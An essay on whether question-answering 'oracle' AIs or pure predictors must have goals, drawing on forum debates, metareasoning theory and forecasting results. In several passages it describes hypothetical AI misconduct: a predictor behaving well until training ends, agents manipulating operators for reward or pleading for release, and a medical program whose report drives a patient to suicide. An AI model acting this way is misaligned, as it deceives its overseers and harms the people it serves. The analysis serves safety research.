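*Dreams of Friendliness* replies to people who wanted to build an oracle AI, a superintelligence that would only answer questions, and who said it would need no goals. Yudkowsky argues that a random arrangement of a computer's memory has practically no chance of producing the right 100-bit answer, since there are $2^{100}$ possible answers, and even less chance of being a program that repeatedly gets such answers right. To do this, he argues, the system has to plan what to learn, extract what matters from its data, pick the answer out of all possible responses and improve its own code. The goal of answering questions therefore creates subgoals, such as finding efficient methods and acquiring information.

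He thinks people overlook this because answering a question doesn't feel like pursuing anything. If a stranger asks you the time and you say "7:30", you don't notice wanting anything. But to answer, you turned your head, a skill you learned as a baby, and looked at a watch you had earned the money to buy.

Yudkowsky claims that any process that hits such a small target must be a powerful optimiser, whether or not we say it has a "goal", and that powerful optimisers have side effects. For example, natural selection favoured only replication, but it produced humans, who have altered much of the Earth's land for their own reasons.

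Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known objection in 2012, reprinted in a forum post as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Google Maps plans routes better than any person, yet it doesn't try to maximise any quantity in the world. It scores the possible routes and displays the best. Karnofsky called such a program a tool. Tools and agents both calculate which action would do best by some measure, but an agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows it to a person. He sketched a general version in code, which loops over all possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, scores it and reports the best action.

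In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky objects to the loop in Karnofsky's sketch because no route planner could check every route. He would start with A* search, a standard method that always extends the partial route with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. This works well on maps, where the straight-line distance is a good estimate. But nobody has a perfect way to measure how far apart two positions of a Rubik's Cube are. By Yudkowsky's account, it took about thirty years of mathematics and programming after the puzzle appeared to produce a program that solves any position in at most 20 moves. To outdo humanity at such problems, a machine would have to do original research and write its own code. Yudkowsky thinks the difficulty lies in finding good plans without trying them all, which Karnofsky's sketch leaves out.

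Karnofsky replied by proposing an efficient approximation of AIXI that would print its policy instead of executing it and let people question it about the consequences. Yudkowsky replied that the programs inside AIXI are unlabelled. One might model the world as atoms and another as a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change by simple rules), and AIXI's formula uses only the input they predict. People therefore couldn't ask it to optimise anything except that input. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the machine, but it doesn't show that the machine has a goal of its own.

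The whole exchange also concerns planners, which rank actions by a score from the start, while a Solomonoff predictor ranks no actions. Only the point about search applies to both, because a bounded predictor can't run every program, just as a route planner can't check every route.

One commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* compared the two men to engineers arguing over whether digital circuits are made of NOR gates or NAND gates, when either kind can be built from the other. Similarly, a program that ranks options becomes an agent if someone adds a step that executes the best one, and an agent can be given the job of ranking options. Being able to build an oracle out of an agent doesn't mean that every oracle contains an agent.

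### Three claims in one

The argument moves between three claims, and they need different evidence:

- *Target.* The system's search ends in a small set of outputs, such as accurate forecasts.
- *Value of computation.* The system chooses what to compute by estimating how much each computation would help.
- *Outside plans.* The system makes plans about the world beyond its own computation, for example to get more hardware or data, because they would improve its output.

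A predictor would be dangerous in the way Yudkowsky has in mind only if it made plans about the outside world. Some people infer such plans directly from the aim of predicting accurately. A commenter named Vladimir wrote that accurate beliefs are a narrow target like any other, so the usual subgoal of acquiring resources follows. Another commenter, Shane, had suggested a system that only takes in data and updates a huge probability distribution, which people could then consult. Shane replied that this program runs its update and halts. He called it a very fancy GZIP, after the common file-compression program, since good compression and good prediction are equivalent.

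Sorting shows that Vladimir's inference is too quick. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to order 20 cards, and a standard sorting program finds the right one every time. It does this by following a fixed procedure, without estimating which comparisons are worth making or trying to get faster hardware. The person who invented the procedure had already done the clever part. Yudkowsky can fairly reply that nobody has such a procedure for superhuman prediction, so the machine will have to find much of it for itself, which makes the choice of computations the important step.

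### Choosing computations by their value

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out a theory of this choice around 1990, called rational metareasoning. It treats thinking as a series of purchases. Let $b$ be what the system believes now, $c$ a computation it could perform, and $b'$ what it would believe afterwards. In the simplest form, which looks only one computation ahead, the value of $c$ is

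$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b)=\mathbb{E}_{b'}\Big[\max_a U(a\mid b')\Big]-\max_a U(a\mid b)-\mathrm{cost}(c)$$

where $U(a\mid b)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ given the beliefs $b$. A computation is worth its cost if it is likely enough to change the decision for the better. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), which applies the idea to chatbots' reasoning, gives the everyday contrast between swerving around an obstacle and choosing a retirement investment. Long deliberation pays only in the second case.

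In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) study an agent that must choose between two options. One is known to succeed half the time. The other has an unknown success rate, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so its expected success rate is also 1/2. The agent can simulate the unknown option before it decides. If the simulation succeeds, the estimate for that option rises to 2/3 and the agent takes it. If it fails, the estimate drops to 1/3 and the agent takes the known option. The expected payoff after one simulation is half of 2/3 plus half of 1/2, or 7/12. That is 1/12 more than without the simulation, so the simulation is worth running if it reduces the payoff by less than 1/12. Later simulations shift the estimate less and less. Hay and colleagues prove that if each simulation reduces the payoff by 0.01, the best policy never runs more than 22.

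For a predictor, the "action" is the forecast and its utility is the log loss with the sign reversed. In the earlier example, programs A, B and C have all printed 0101 and then their next bit, while the five-bit program D has printed 0101 and is still running. Suppose the predictor expects D to print another bit and thinks 0 and 1 equally likely. Its forecast for a 0 is then 11/14. Running D to the next bit will move the forecast to 6/7 or 5/7, which by the predictor's own estimate reduces log loss by 0.022 bits on average. If D had nine bits instead of five, the reduction would be only about 0.00014 bits. A predictor that valued its computations this way would run the five-bit program before the nine-bit one unless it took more than about 160 times as long.

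So the theory applies to predictors. Eric Horvitz built a system close to this, called Protos, which he describes in *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*. One part of Protos inferred probabilities from a network of expert knowledge. A second part, the metareasoner, controlled how precisely the first part computed them and determined when to stop computing and act. It is still an open question whether every capable predictor must work like this.

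### Predictors that follow a timetable

Levin search, which Leonid Levin described in 1973, allocates computing time without estimating the value of any computation. It runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of length $l$ bits a share $2^{-l}$ of the time. A three-bit program gets 1/8 of the steps, so if it solves the problem in 1,000 steps of its own, the search finds the solution after about 8,000 steps in total. If the solution instead comes from a six-bit program that also needs 1,000 steps, the search takes about 64,000, because that program gets only 1/64 of the steps.

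Levin meant the method for problems whose solutions are easy to check, but a bounded predictor can use the same timetable, running programs in these proportions and forecasting from those that still fit the data. In the example above, it would give the five-bit program 16 times as many steps as a nine-bit one. A value-based predictor would choose the same order, but the timetable sets it by program length. A commenter on a later forum thread proposed a related shortcut, replacing the Solomonoff prior with the speed prior, which also penalises slow programs.

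This refutes the claim that a predictor must have goals to decide what to compute, but it is a much weaker argument against the claim that a *good* predictor must have them. The factor $2^l$ is harmless at three bits, but it is about a million billion at 50 bits and about $10^{30}$ at 100, and a program that captured anything interesting about the world would be far longer than that. Hay and colleagues make a milder version of this point when they note that classical game-playing programs, which explore moves in a fixed order, waste effort on lines of play that are unpromising or easy to foresee.

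Context tree weighting is a fixed method that runs fast. It predicts the next bit from at most the last $d$ bits. With $d=3$ and a history ending in 101, it updates four sets of counts: one for all bits so far, and one each for the bits that followed 1, 01 and 101. It then uses a formula to combine the counts into the exact weighted average over every possible way of splitting the last $d$ bits into cases. For $d=5$ there are 458,330 ways, but the method updates only six sets of counts. It does the same work at every step, whether the next bit is obvious or uncertain.

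*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) describes MC-AIXI-CTW, a small working relative of AIXI built with this predictor. The agent learned several simple games from scratch, including noughts and crosses and a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze. Context tree weighting predicts the next observation and reward after each action. A separate planner uses those predictions to simulate possible futures, devotes more computation to the ones that look rewarding, and picks an action. Only the planner uses expected reward to choose what to compute, and without it the predictor would still give equally good probabilities for the same history.

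In 2008, Shane named context tree weighting as the kind of machine he meant. Yudkowsky asked whether it could infer Newton's laws. Shane guessed that it couldn't, but he thought a different fixed method might approximate the laws' effect on the data. Yudkowsky thought a machine that couldn't infer the laws would fall well short of an oracle AI. Both could accept that a predictor with a fixed method is harmless, but they disagreed about how capable such a predictor can be.

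The view that goals decide what to compute at every level also leads to a regress. Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation, so something must decide whether that estimate is worth making. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that choosing the best sequence of computations is intractable, although some metareasoning can be better than none or too much. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* proves how hard even simple versions are. In practice, designers end the regress with a rule that the system follows without having weighed it against the alternatives. A common rule values each computation as if it were the last one before acting, and Hay and colleagues show that this tends to stop computation too early. Every real metareasoner therefore has a fixed procedure at its top level, and the dispute is over how much that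 procedure leaves to estimates of value.

### From computations to plans about the world

Even if strong predictors do choose their computations by value, it doesn't follow that they make plans about anything else. *Learning to select computations* (2017) formalizes the theory as a decision problem in which the states are the system's beliefs and the actions are computations, which by definition have no external effects. Each computation carries a penalty, and the system stops when none is worth its penalty. Buying a second computer isn't one of the actions, so getting better at solving this problem will never lead the system to do it.

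A commenter in a 2011 discussion pointed out that a program that searches through chess positions won't hit its opponent in the face with a rook, however much optimisation goes into winning. The program reasons only about the game. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* describes the ability it lacks, which is to reason across domains, from the game to the real world. A person can see that a move will win a game, that winning the game will win a tournament, and that the prize money will pay for renting a car to drive to the supermarket for milk.

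Unlike a program that only has to model a board game, a predictor of everything has to model computers, electricity and the people who run data centres, because these appear in its data. Vladimir later offered a better argument, which he called a semi-technical guess. A system might model the world well enough to treat its own hardware and its surroundings as parts of a single computational process. It could then use matter outside its hardware to continue the same computation, sometimes more efficiently. Shane found this plausible. He still thought a huge GZIP would remain GZIP, but he allowed that the line between such systems and ones that treat their environment as a resource might be very thin.

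A system whose model contains data centres can predict what would happen if it had another one. To act on that prediction, it would also need an output that could bring the data centre about and a rule that selects outputs for such results, which the guess doesn't mention. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent has both, but a bounded predictor on Levin's timetable has neither, even if one of its programs perfectly simulates the computer it runs on.

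Langosco (2022), in *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, tries to explain where the rule would come from in a trained network. Long before it could escape confinement, a capable predictor would be making "thousands of decisions per second" about which inputs to attend to, which computations to do first, and whether to pursue a line of thought or give an answer. Training has shaped all of these decisions to serve accuracy. If the network then becomes able to do something new, such as hacking its own hardware to get more resources, it would naturally generalise by using the new ability for the same purpose. Langosco grants that this isn't logically necessary and offers it as a low-confidence default assumption.

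I think the argument is weakest where it calls the predictor's choices of what to compute "decisions". In a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, an attention mechanism weights some parts of the input more heavily than others. The network computes these weights with a fixed formula from numbers set by training. It doesn't compare options or forecast the results of attending to one part instead of another. Training favoured attention patterns that lowered the loss, much as evolution favoured reflexes that kept animals alive, but an animal doesn't need a plan to stay alive in order to blink. The argument requires the network to contain a general procedure for working out what would raise accuracy. If the network has only learned many useful habits, it has no such procedure that could extend to hacking.

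A commenter questioned whether such a procedure would survive training. Gradient descent improves these networks through many small changes, each of which lowers the loss on past data. A half-formed planner would sometimes give a worse forecast now to get better ones later, which would raise the loss, so the next update would weaken the planner. Langosco answered that a planner too weak to act on the world would behave just like an ordinary predictor, and that a stronger one would realise it was in training and behave well until training ended. The commenter replied that the same argument would apply to a network that predicts well in training and crashes after deployment, or to one that shows a picture of a paperclip after deployment. Training can't rule out any of these networks by behaviour alone, but that gives no reason to expect the planner in particular.

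Langosco replies that general problem-solving helps with hard prediction tasks, whereas crashing never helps with any. Training is therefore more likely to produce the planner than the system in the paperclip example. But this argument supports a planner that works on the problem at hand, and its planning could be limited to the computation itself. Training that can also reward a forecast's later effects is a separate case.

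### The case that agents will simply be better

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that people will replace tools with agents because agents do better. This argument doesn't depend on what goes on inside a single predictor.

Half of the case is economic. If a human reviewer takes up half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of the whole process. The better the program gets, the more its owner gains from removing the human. Something similar happened in "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of a program. By about 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong square. This is a good reason to expect companies to build agents, and by 2026 they have built many, but customers' preference for agents doesn't give a predictor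 a goal.

The other half, about intelligence, bears directly on prediction. Gwern describes how a learning system benefits from choosing which parts of an input to examine, how long to compute, which examples to train on, what new data to ask for, and finally how to design its successor. Gwern sees no sharp boundary between an algorithm and its environment along this progression.

The clearest gains come from choosing data. Suppose every number from 0 to 1 is labeled "low" below some unknown threshold and "high" above it. A learner given randomly chosen examples needs on the order of a thousand labels to locate the threshold to within about a thousandth. A learner that picks its own examples needs only ten, because it can request the label of the midpoint, then of the midpoint of the remaining half, and so on. The passive learner can't close this gap by processing its random labels better.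 In this respect, planning the acquisition of knowledge, as Yudkowsky puts it, gives a learner a large advantage.

Yet the learner that halves the interval follows a rule as fixed as a sorting program's. The labels it queries are already settled, so its queries give it information without changing them. Choosing which record to request from a database is similar. But if the system can run experiments, spend money or persuade people to do things, its requests alter the world it predicts. So there is a boundary, and it depends on what the outputs can affect and on what selects them. It may be hard to draw in a real system with internet access.

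Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent can never be worse than the best tool: an agent can always decline to act, in which case it is a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and a long enough horizon for its exploration to be worthwhile. Elsewhere in the essay, Gwern concedes that this flexibility is harder to implement and can take much more computation to train. A further difficulty for predictors is that an agent rewarded for accuracy can also raise its score with something like the delusion box, which a tool cannot do.

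One of Gwern's examples is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. It first learned to predict the moves of human players and then played against itself, which took it from professional to superhuman strength. But the task changed between the two stages, from predicting what a person would play to winning. Self-play made the program a better player, and there is no reason to think it also improved its predictions of human moves.

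### Improving a predictor without giving it the world

Self-improvement is the part of Yudkowsky's argument that fixed methods seem least able to match. In 2011 a forum user named Karl proposed a way to get it without outside plans, in *Is it possible to build a safe oracle AI?*. His scheme uses a *program predictor*, which takes a program as input and guesses in reasonable time what the program would output if someone ran it to the end. An accurate one would give a good bounded predictor, because one could use it to guess what all those unrun programs would print. Karl's steps are as follows:

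1. Start with a program predictor that is good enough to improve on.
2. Use it to guess which program, shorter than some number $N$ of bits, would within $T$ steps write out the most accurate new program predictor.
3. Run that program and check the accuracy of what it writes.
4. If the result isn't accurate enough, put it in place of the old predictor and repeat.

There is a target here, and a formula that scores candidates for accuracy. (Whether that score should be called a "utility function" is disputed.) But the score concerns the outputs of programs, which are mathematical facts, so acquiring hardware would not improve any candidate's score. When a commenter worried that an oracle would request resources and clarifications while it worked, Karl stressed that his system never makes requests of anyone.

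The problem is in step 3. Another commenter asked how anyone could check a program predictor's accuracy without already having a better one. Karl answered that the definite standard is to run every program up to some length for an enormous number of steps and compare the results with the predictions. Since nobody can do that, the scheme uses the current program predictor to guess the result of that comparison. The commenter pointed out that the old predictor is then used to evaluate the new one, so nothing in the process favors correcting the old one's faults.

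Karl's defence was that a good program predictor would predict that it gets some programs wrong. That is true but not enough, because an overall error rate doesn't show which predictions are wrong. Suppose the predictor wrongly predicts that programs with a certain kind of loop always print 0. It may well report that it is wrong about 10% of programs in general, but when it compares two candidates on a program with such a loop, it will favour the one that repeats its mistake.

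Running the programs that finish quickly and comparing their outputs with the predictions gives some independent evidence. This catches errors on programs that need little compute, but a program predictor is meant to handle those that need a lot. The commenter also suggested testing how well a candidate compresses the output of randomly configured finite-state machines, simple devices with a fixed number of internal states. That test takes little compute and doesn't rely on the old predictor, but it covers only a narrow class of sources. A candidate could pass it and still be poor at predicting anything that needs more memory.

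Karl's scheme shows that one can describe self-improvement with a purely mathematical target, but not that the improvement would happen. The usual way to find out whether a predictor is any good is to compare its forecasts with new data, which requires information from the outside world. The predictor doesn't need plans for this, because a person can collect the data and run the test, as when a laboratory evaluates a network on text it hasn't seen.

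### Evidence from trained predictors

For most of this dispute, nobody had a powerful predictor to examine. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) came closer by training networks on strings that a universal machine printed when running random programs, which is the kind of data the Solomonoff prior describes. The networks were trained to predict each next symbol with low log loss. Because new programs keep arriving, a network can't memorise the data and has to learn how to find the pattern in each new string. Larger networks did better, and some of what they learned carried over to other families of sequences. On one of these families, the best networks came close to context tree weighting, which is the ideal predictor for that family.

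Bloem's *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) generated structured training data in a different way, by passing random noise through neural networks with random parameters. Models trained on this data could predict various kinds of real data they had never seen, and larger models did this better. When Bloem trained the models further on real data, they learned faster than models trained from scratch.

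In both projects, a procedure outside the network chose the training data, and the network computed on a fixed schedule. It could not request an example or spend more computation on a hard symbol. It still developed general skill at finding patterns, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such skill requires a system to plan how it acquires knowledge. However, the models were small and not superintelligent, and the sequences were mostly short. The results show that a system with a fixed schedule can achieve more than Levin search suggested, but they don't establish the limits of this approach.

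Forecasting real events is a harder test. Forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark ForecastBench, published *How well can large language models predict the future?* It reports a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an excellent record at such questions, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. The best language model in the sample, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. GPT-4.5 answers directly, without the long written reasoning that newer models learn through reinforcement learning, yet it beat models that do reason this way. GPT-4.5 was also unusually large, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Still, a text predictor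 with little training in how to direct its own thinking was at least competitive with the reasoning models.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning directly, rewarding it for accurate forecasts on about 110,000 questions. Averaging seven of its forecasts per question gave a Brier score of 0.193, which statistically matched OpenAI's much larger reasoning model o1. The questions were harder than ForecastBench's, so the scores aren't comparable. The model was also better calibrated than o1, meaning that events it gave a 70% chance happened closer to 70% of the time. Training favored lines of thought that improved accuracy, and this made up for a large difference in size. Among the forecasting results, this is the best support for the view that choosing computations well matters a great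 deal. The researchers supplied the news headlines the model used, so none of the gain came from the model gathering its own evidence.

Search also helps. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a language model writes search queries, reads the news articles they return and then makes a forecast. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.179, against 0.149 for the human crowd on the same questions. Without the articles and without extra training on good forecasts, the score was 0.206. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) let the model decide what to look up next based on what it had just read, then combined and recalibrated several such forecasts. It matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench but did worse than the prices on busy prediction markets.

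| System | What it chooses for itself | Brier score | Comparison on the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | almost nothing | 0.101 | superforecasters 0.081 |
| Turtel and colleagues' model | its line of reasoning | 0.193 | about equal to o1 |
| Halawi and colleagues' system | its search queries | 0.179 | human crowd 0.149 |

Much of the gain from search must come from the articles themselves, since a model that stopped learning last year can't know about last week's election. A person, or a script that searched for the words of the question, could supply many of the same articles. An experiment could isolate the value of letting the model choose what to search for by fixing the model and the number of articles and varying only who writes the queries. The figures from Halawi and colleagues don't separate these effects from each other or from the effect of the extra training.

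This evidence suggests that the value of computation is a matter of degree. Predictors that direct their own reasoning and searches tend to forecast better for their size, so Yudkowsky was right that there would be pressure towards such predictors, and developers have built them. Unlike Levin's timetable, a predictor that runs searches produces outputs that reach beyond the computation before the forecast is finished. A query to a news archive has very little effect on the world, but if a system could send emails or place bets, the same training would reward any email or bet that improved its score.

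## The view that a predictor is a formula and wants nothing

In April 2011, another commenter in the forum thread about Karl's scheme disputed Yudkowsky's claim that an AI needs goals to decide how to think. The commenter wrote that a system that approximates Solomonoff prediction could just be a box that predicts the next bit. The commenter agreed that reinforcement learners are frightening, because AIXI "can and will manipulate you into rewarding it".

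### What the box can print

The commenter imagined a black box that printed the exact Solomonoff probabilities, though no computer could. Such a box would not try to manipulate its operator, for instance by hiding patterns in its forecasts that cause epileptic seizures, because the formula would fix every number it printed. In the example with programs A, B and C, the probability of a 0 after 0101 is 5/6. If the box printed 0.84 to upset the operator, it would no longer be printing Solomonoff probabilities.

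The exact formula does not fully determine the output of a bounded predictor. Suppose the predictor prints ten decimal places, and only the first three match the formula. The other seven depend on which programs it had time to run, and they could in principle carry a pattern. But the algorithm would need a step that chooses those digits for their effect on the operator, and neither Levin search nor context tree weighting has one. Any other approximation has to be checked for such a step. The commenter accepted this, and claimed only that safety may be easy to demonstrate for some designs.

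Two of the commenter's other examples are weaker. One is the chess program that never hits its opponent with a rook. The other is an AI that is certain its own Game of Life, a cellular automaton, is the only universe, so it would not try to conquer ours. Both programs are harmless because they have no information about the real world. A Solomonoff predictor that reads real-world data can't be safe for that reason, so its safety has to depend on how it produces its output.

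### Right and wrong forecasts

Someone else in the thread argued more briefly that the predictor is safe because Solomonoff induction isn't trying to minimise its error rate. In a 2012 discussion of oracle AI, a commenter applied the same idea to computable approximations such as Levin search. The commenter argued that such a system seems to treat correct and incorrect forecasts the same way, so there is no more reason to think it wants to be right than to think it wants to be wrong.

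In the running example, a 0 would eliminate program B, and a 1 would eliminate A and C. The predictor follows the same rule in both cases. It never calculates its log loss, which appears only in the theorems that people prove about it. A bounded predictor would keep following the same rule even on Putnam's sequence, where every new bit goes against its forecast.

Still, the word "symmetry" claims slightly too much. The update keeps programs that were right about the past and removes programs that were wrong, which is why the forecasts improve. A rule that did the reverse would predict terribly. So the formula does favour accuracy, but only in programs and only about bits that have already arrived. It never makes a future more probable on the grounds that the forecast would score well in it. (Bengio and co-authors turned a related symmetry between futures into a formal condition, consequence-invariance,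 in 2026.)

### Whether minimising log loss is a goal

The main objection is that Bayesian prediction minimises expected log loss, so the predictor has an objective after all. The mathematics behind this is correct. Let $p$ be the probability of a 0 given the data, and $q$ the probability that the predictor announces. The expected log loss is

$$L(q;p)=-p\log_2 q-(1-p)\log_2(1-q)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives $q=p$, so the best announcement is the probability itself. When $p=5/6$, the average loss is 0.65 bits for announcing 5/6, 1 bit for announcing 1/2, and about 1.12 bits for announcing 0.99.

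The programs' shares of the weight solve a minimisation problem too. Let $w_i$ be the prior weight of program $i$, and let $s_i$ be any shares that add up to one across the programs that still fit the data. Define

$$F(s)=\sum_i s_i\log_2\frac{s_i}{w_i}$$

which measures how far the shares depart from the prior weights. If $W$ is the total weight of the surviving programs, this can be rearranged to

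$$F(s)=\sum_i s_i\log_2\frac{s_i}{w_i/W}-\log_2 W$$

The sum on the right is never negative, and it is zero only when every $s_i$ equals $w_i/W$. Those are exactly the shares that the Solomonoff formula assigns. For the three programs with weights 1/8, 1/32 and 1/32, the numbers are:

| Shares of A, B and C | $F$ in bits |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 3.00 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2.75 |
| 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 (Solomonoff) | 2.42 |

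On this view, the predictor no more pursues low $F$ than a thrown stone pursues low action. The action is a number that physicists assign to every path the stone might take, by adding up its kinetic energy minus its potential energy over the flight. On the real path the action is stationary, meaning that a tiny change of path makes almost no difference to it. A one-kilogram stone that is thrown straight up and lands two seconds later rises 4.9 metres, and its action is about −32 joule-seconds. If it lay on the ground for the two seconds, or flew twice as high in the same time, the action would be zero. The real path has the lowest action of all, but the stone follows it because gravity changes its velocity from moment to moment, not because it compares paths.

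Any calculation solves some minimisation problem. When a calculator adds 2 and 2, its answer $y$ minimises $(y-4)^2$. If solving a minimisation problem were enough to have a goal, every calculator would have one, and we couldn't use the word "goal" to identify which systems to worry about.

The stone is a less good comparison for some bounded predictors. A program may find its shares by starting with a rough guess and adjusting it repeatedly to lower $F$, and then the minimisation describes what the program does as well as where it ends up. Even so, it matters what the program is able to vary. In $L(q;p)$ the predictor varies $q$, while the data fix $p$. The loss would also fall if $p$ itself moved towards 0 or 1. The best possible forecast costs 0.65 bits when $p$ is 5/6 but only 0.08 bits when $p$ is 0.99. A prediction-seeking agent can exploit this, because it also chooses an action $a$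 that changes the probability:

$$\text{predictor: }\min_q L(q;p)\qquad\qquad\text{agent: }\min_{a,\,q} L(q;p_a)$$

The delusion box is a solution to the agent's problem and isn't available in the predictor's.

A critic in the 2011 thread conflated the two problems. The critic suggested that a program asked for the most accurate approximation it can find has a kind of real-world goal, since the world would be much easier to predict without humans. The commenter answered that the box isn't trying to make the world less variable and only outputs beliefs computed from its input. That is a good answer as long as announcing $q$ doesn't change $p$. In the next reply, the critic challenged this assumption and persuaded the commenter to retreat.

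### Support vector machines and null outputs

The same disagreement came up later in a forum thread about ordinary machine learning. One participant defended an oracle consisting of a very general learning algorithm with no utility function or decision procedure. People would read its conclusions through a debug view, as programmers inspect the memory of a running program. An opponent doubted that this made sense, because every practical learning algorithm seems to have a utility function.

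The opponent's example was the support vector machine, a method for sorting things into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. It represents each email as a point and looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the classes. The opponent treated the width of the margin as the utility. The oracle's defender objected that finding the maximum of a function isn't planning a sequence of actions. The opponent replied that the most popular algorithm for these machines does proceed by a sequence of steps and uses rules of thumb to pick the next one. These steps only change numbers in memory, but the same is true of the moves a chess program considers.

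The opponent was right about the algorithm, but this gives little reason to think an oracle is dangerous. A support vector machine's margin is a property of a fixed set of emails, and none of the steps available to the algorithm would send anyone a new email that was easier to classify. Both participants agreed that support vector machines are harmless. If these machines have utility functions, then a system can have one without trying to change the world.

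They also argued about whether a machine can do nothing. The opponent quoted Yudkowsky's remark that a string of zeros sent to a robot arm is as much an output as any other string. The defender insisted that a null output exists, and that a classifier which only reports "in the class" or "not in the class" doesn't, as far as it knows, make any outside event more or less likely. The opponent's last and best point was that a general learner could find out from its data that it exists, that people read its debug view, and how they react. It would then know that its internal steps have effects outside.

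### Having effects and being chosen for them

Every computer affects its surroundings. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky points out that a spinning hard drive's gravity moves things outside the room by distances measured in neutron diameters, and that chaotic physics can magnify tiny disturbances. He was responding to a proposal to give an oracle an infinite penalty for affecting the world in any way except by answering questions. The oracle would incur the penalty whatever it did, so the penalty couldn't guide its behaviour.

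A reader of the essay added that hard drives used to be so large that programmers could make them creep across the floor, and would even race them. This illustrates the distinction needed in the dispute, between having an effect and acting in order to produce it. A drive that shakes during ordinary work has an effect on the floor, but in a race the programmer chooses the reads and writes because they will move the drive.

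A forecast can affect people without being chosen for that effect. Suppose a weather service announces a 30% chance of rain and people take umbrellas. The umbrellas are a side effect if the data support 30%. But if the data support 10% and the service says 30% to make people carry umbrellas, it has chosen the forecast for its effect. An agent can also choose silence for its effects, so it doesn't matter much whether some output counts as null.

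A general learner may know how people will react to its outputs, but it would need a further step to choose outputs based on those reactions. A meteorologist who knows that a forecast of rain will make people take umbrellas can still announce what the data support. In 2011, a commenter warned that a machine able to predict a whole journal issue could simulate a person well enough to write a persuasive plea for its own release. It probably could, but its forecast of the journal would contain such a plea only if the journal was likely to print one.

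*What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* gives an example of the missing step. A medical program searches for a report that will make a patient's disease disappear at the lowest cost. It tells the patient that a painful death is certain, the patient commits suicide, and the program counts the disease as gone. One participant replied that this program is still designed as an agent, and that a tool would work out its answer separately from how to present it, so it wouldn't use the presentation to make the answer true.

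A participant in another forum exchange proposed a rough practical test for whether a system is an agent. An agent that wants a certain outcome has to change its outputs when people plan to respond differently, whereas an oracle's answers should follow a standard such as truth, whatever people intend to do with them. The participant set aside self-fulfilling prophecies, where the true answer depends on the response. Another participant asked about a person who requests code for a robot and runs whatever the oracle prints. The code might well pursue an outcome, because the person asked for code that does. The selection for consequences then comes from the request, and the robot may be dangerous even if the oracle is not an agent.

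### Byrnes's oracles

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has tried to describe learning systems that could not choose answers because of the effects those answers would have. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), he proposes a predictor whose model of the world has no concept of "me". If it ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might learn from news stories that this computer hosts an AI project, but it wouldn't conclude that it was that project. To find a cure for cancer, people would have it calculate the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers a cure within ten years, then read the treatment off the scenario.

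Byrnes later corrected two of his own examples. He had written that any deterministic computation from input to output would qualify, but decided this was wrong. He had also listed a hypercomputer running Solomonoff induction, but realised that it selects a program that predicts the data well, and it isn't obvious that this program will lack a concept of itself. This limits the box argument, because even if a formula has no goal, the programs it weighs may contain almost anything.

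One critic in the comments agreed that such an oracle would probably be safe, but thought that we have "no idea how to do this". The critic expected large language models and brain-like systems to learn about themselves, because a system predicts the world better if it knows that it is part of the world. Byrnes replied that to steer events, a system must know both what it is doing internally and what this causes outside. He wanted to prevent the first kind of knowledge through careful software design.

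The alternative is to remove every trace of the system's influence from its data. Another commenter, citing experience at an advertising company, doubted that this would work. The company had removed personal details from its records to the legal standard, but its staff later found they could still narrow a record down to about three people.

Byrnes has since suggested a *non-consequentialist oracle*, which restricts how the system answers. It searches its model of the world for a fixed number of steps and returns its best guess, without modelling what the answer will cause. He argues that it could never deceive or manipulate anyone, since both require a model of the effects of one's words. He says it is still an open question how to build one.

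A commenter's counterexample to the earlier design also applies to this one. Evolution has no model of itself or of the future, yet it has produced organisms that protect themselves and gather resources. The reply in the thread was that bacteria find useful behaviour at random and keep it because the survivors reproduce, whereas a self-unaware oracle would protect itself no more often than chance. The claim about the oracle is true only if nobody keeps the answers that work. If a company generated a thousand random wordings of each answer and retrained the oracle on the ones that customers acted on, the oracle would become more persuasive without ever modelling a customer's reaction. So a real system would need a restriction on its training as well as on how it answers.

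Byrnes also recognises that an oracle without aims can give disastrous advice. If asked for a future in which cancer disappears, it might describe a plague that kills everyone, or it might describe an attractive treatment and leave out, as an irrelevant detail, that the treatment starts a plague. He would ask follow-up questions about lifespan, the environment and how the treatment works in cells. He expects the answers to be imperfect but not manipulative.

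### Goal agnosticism

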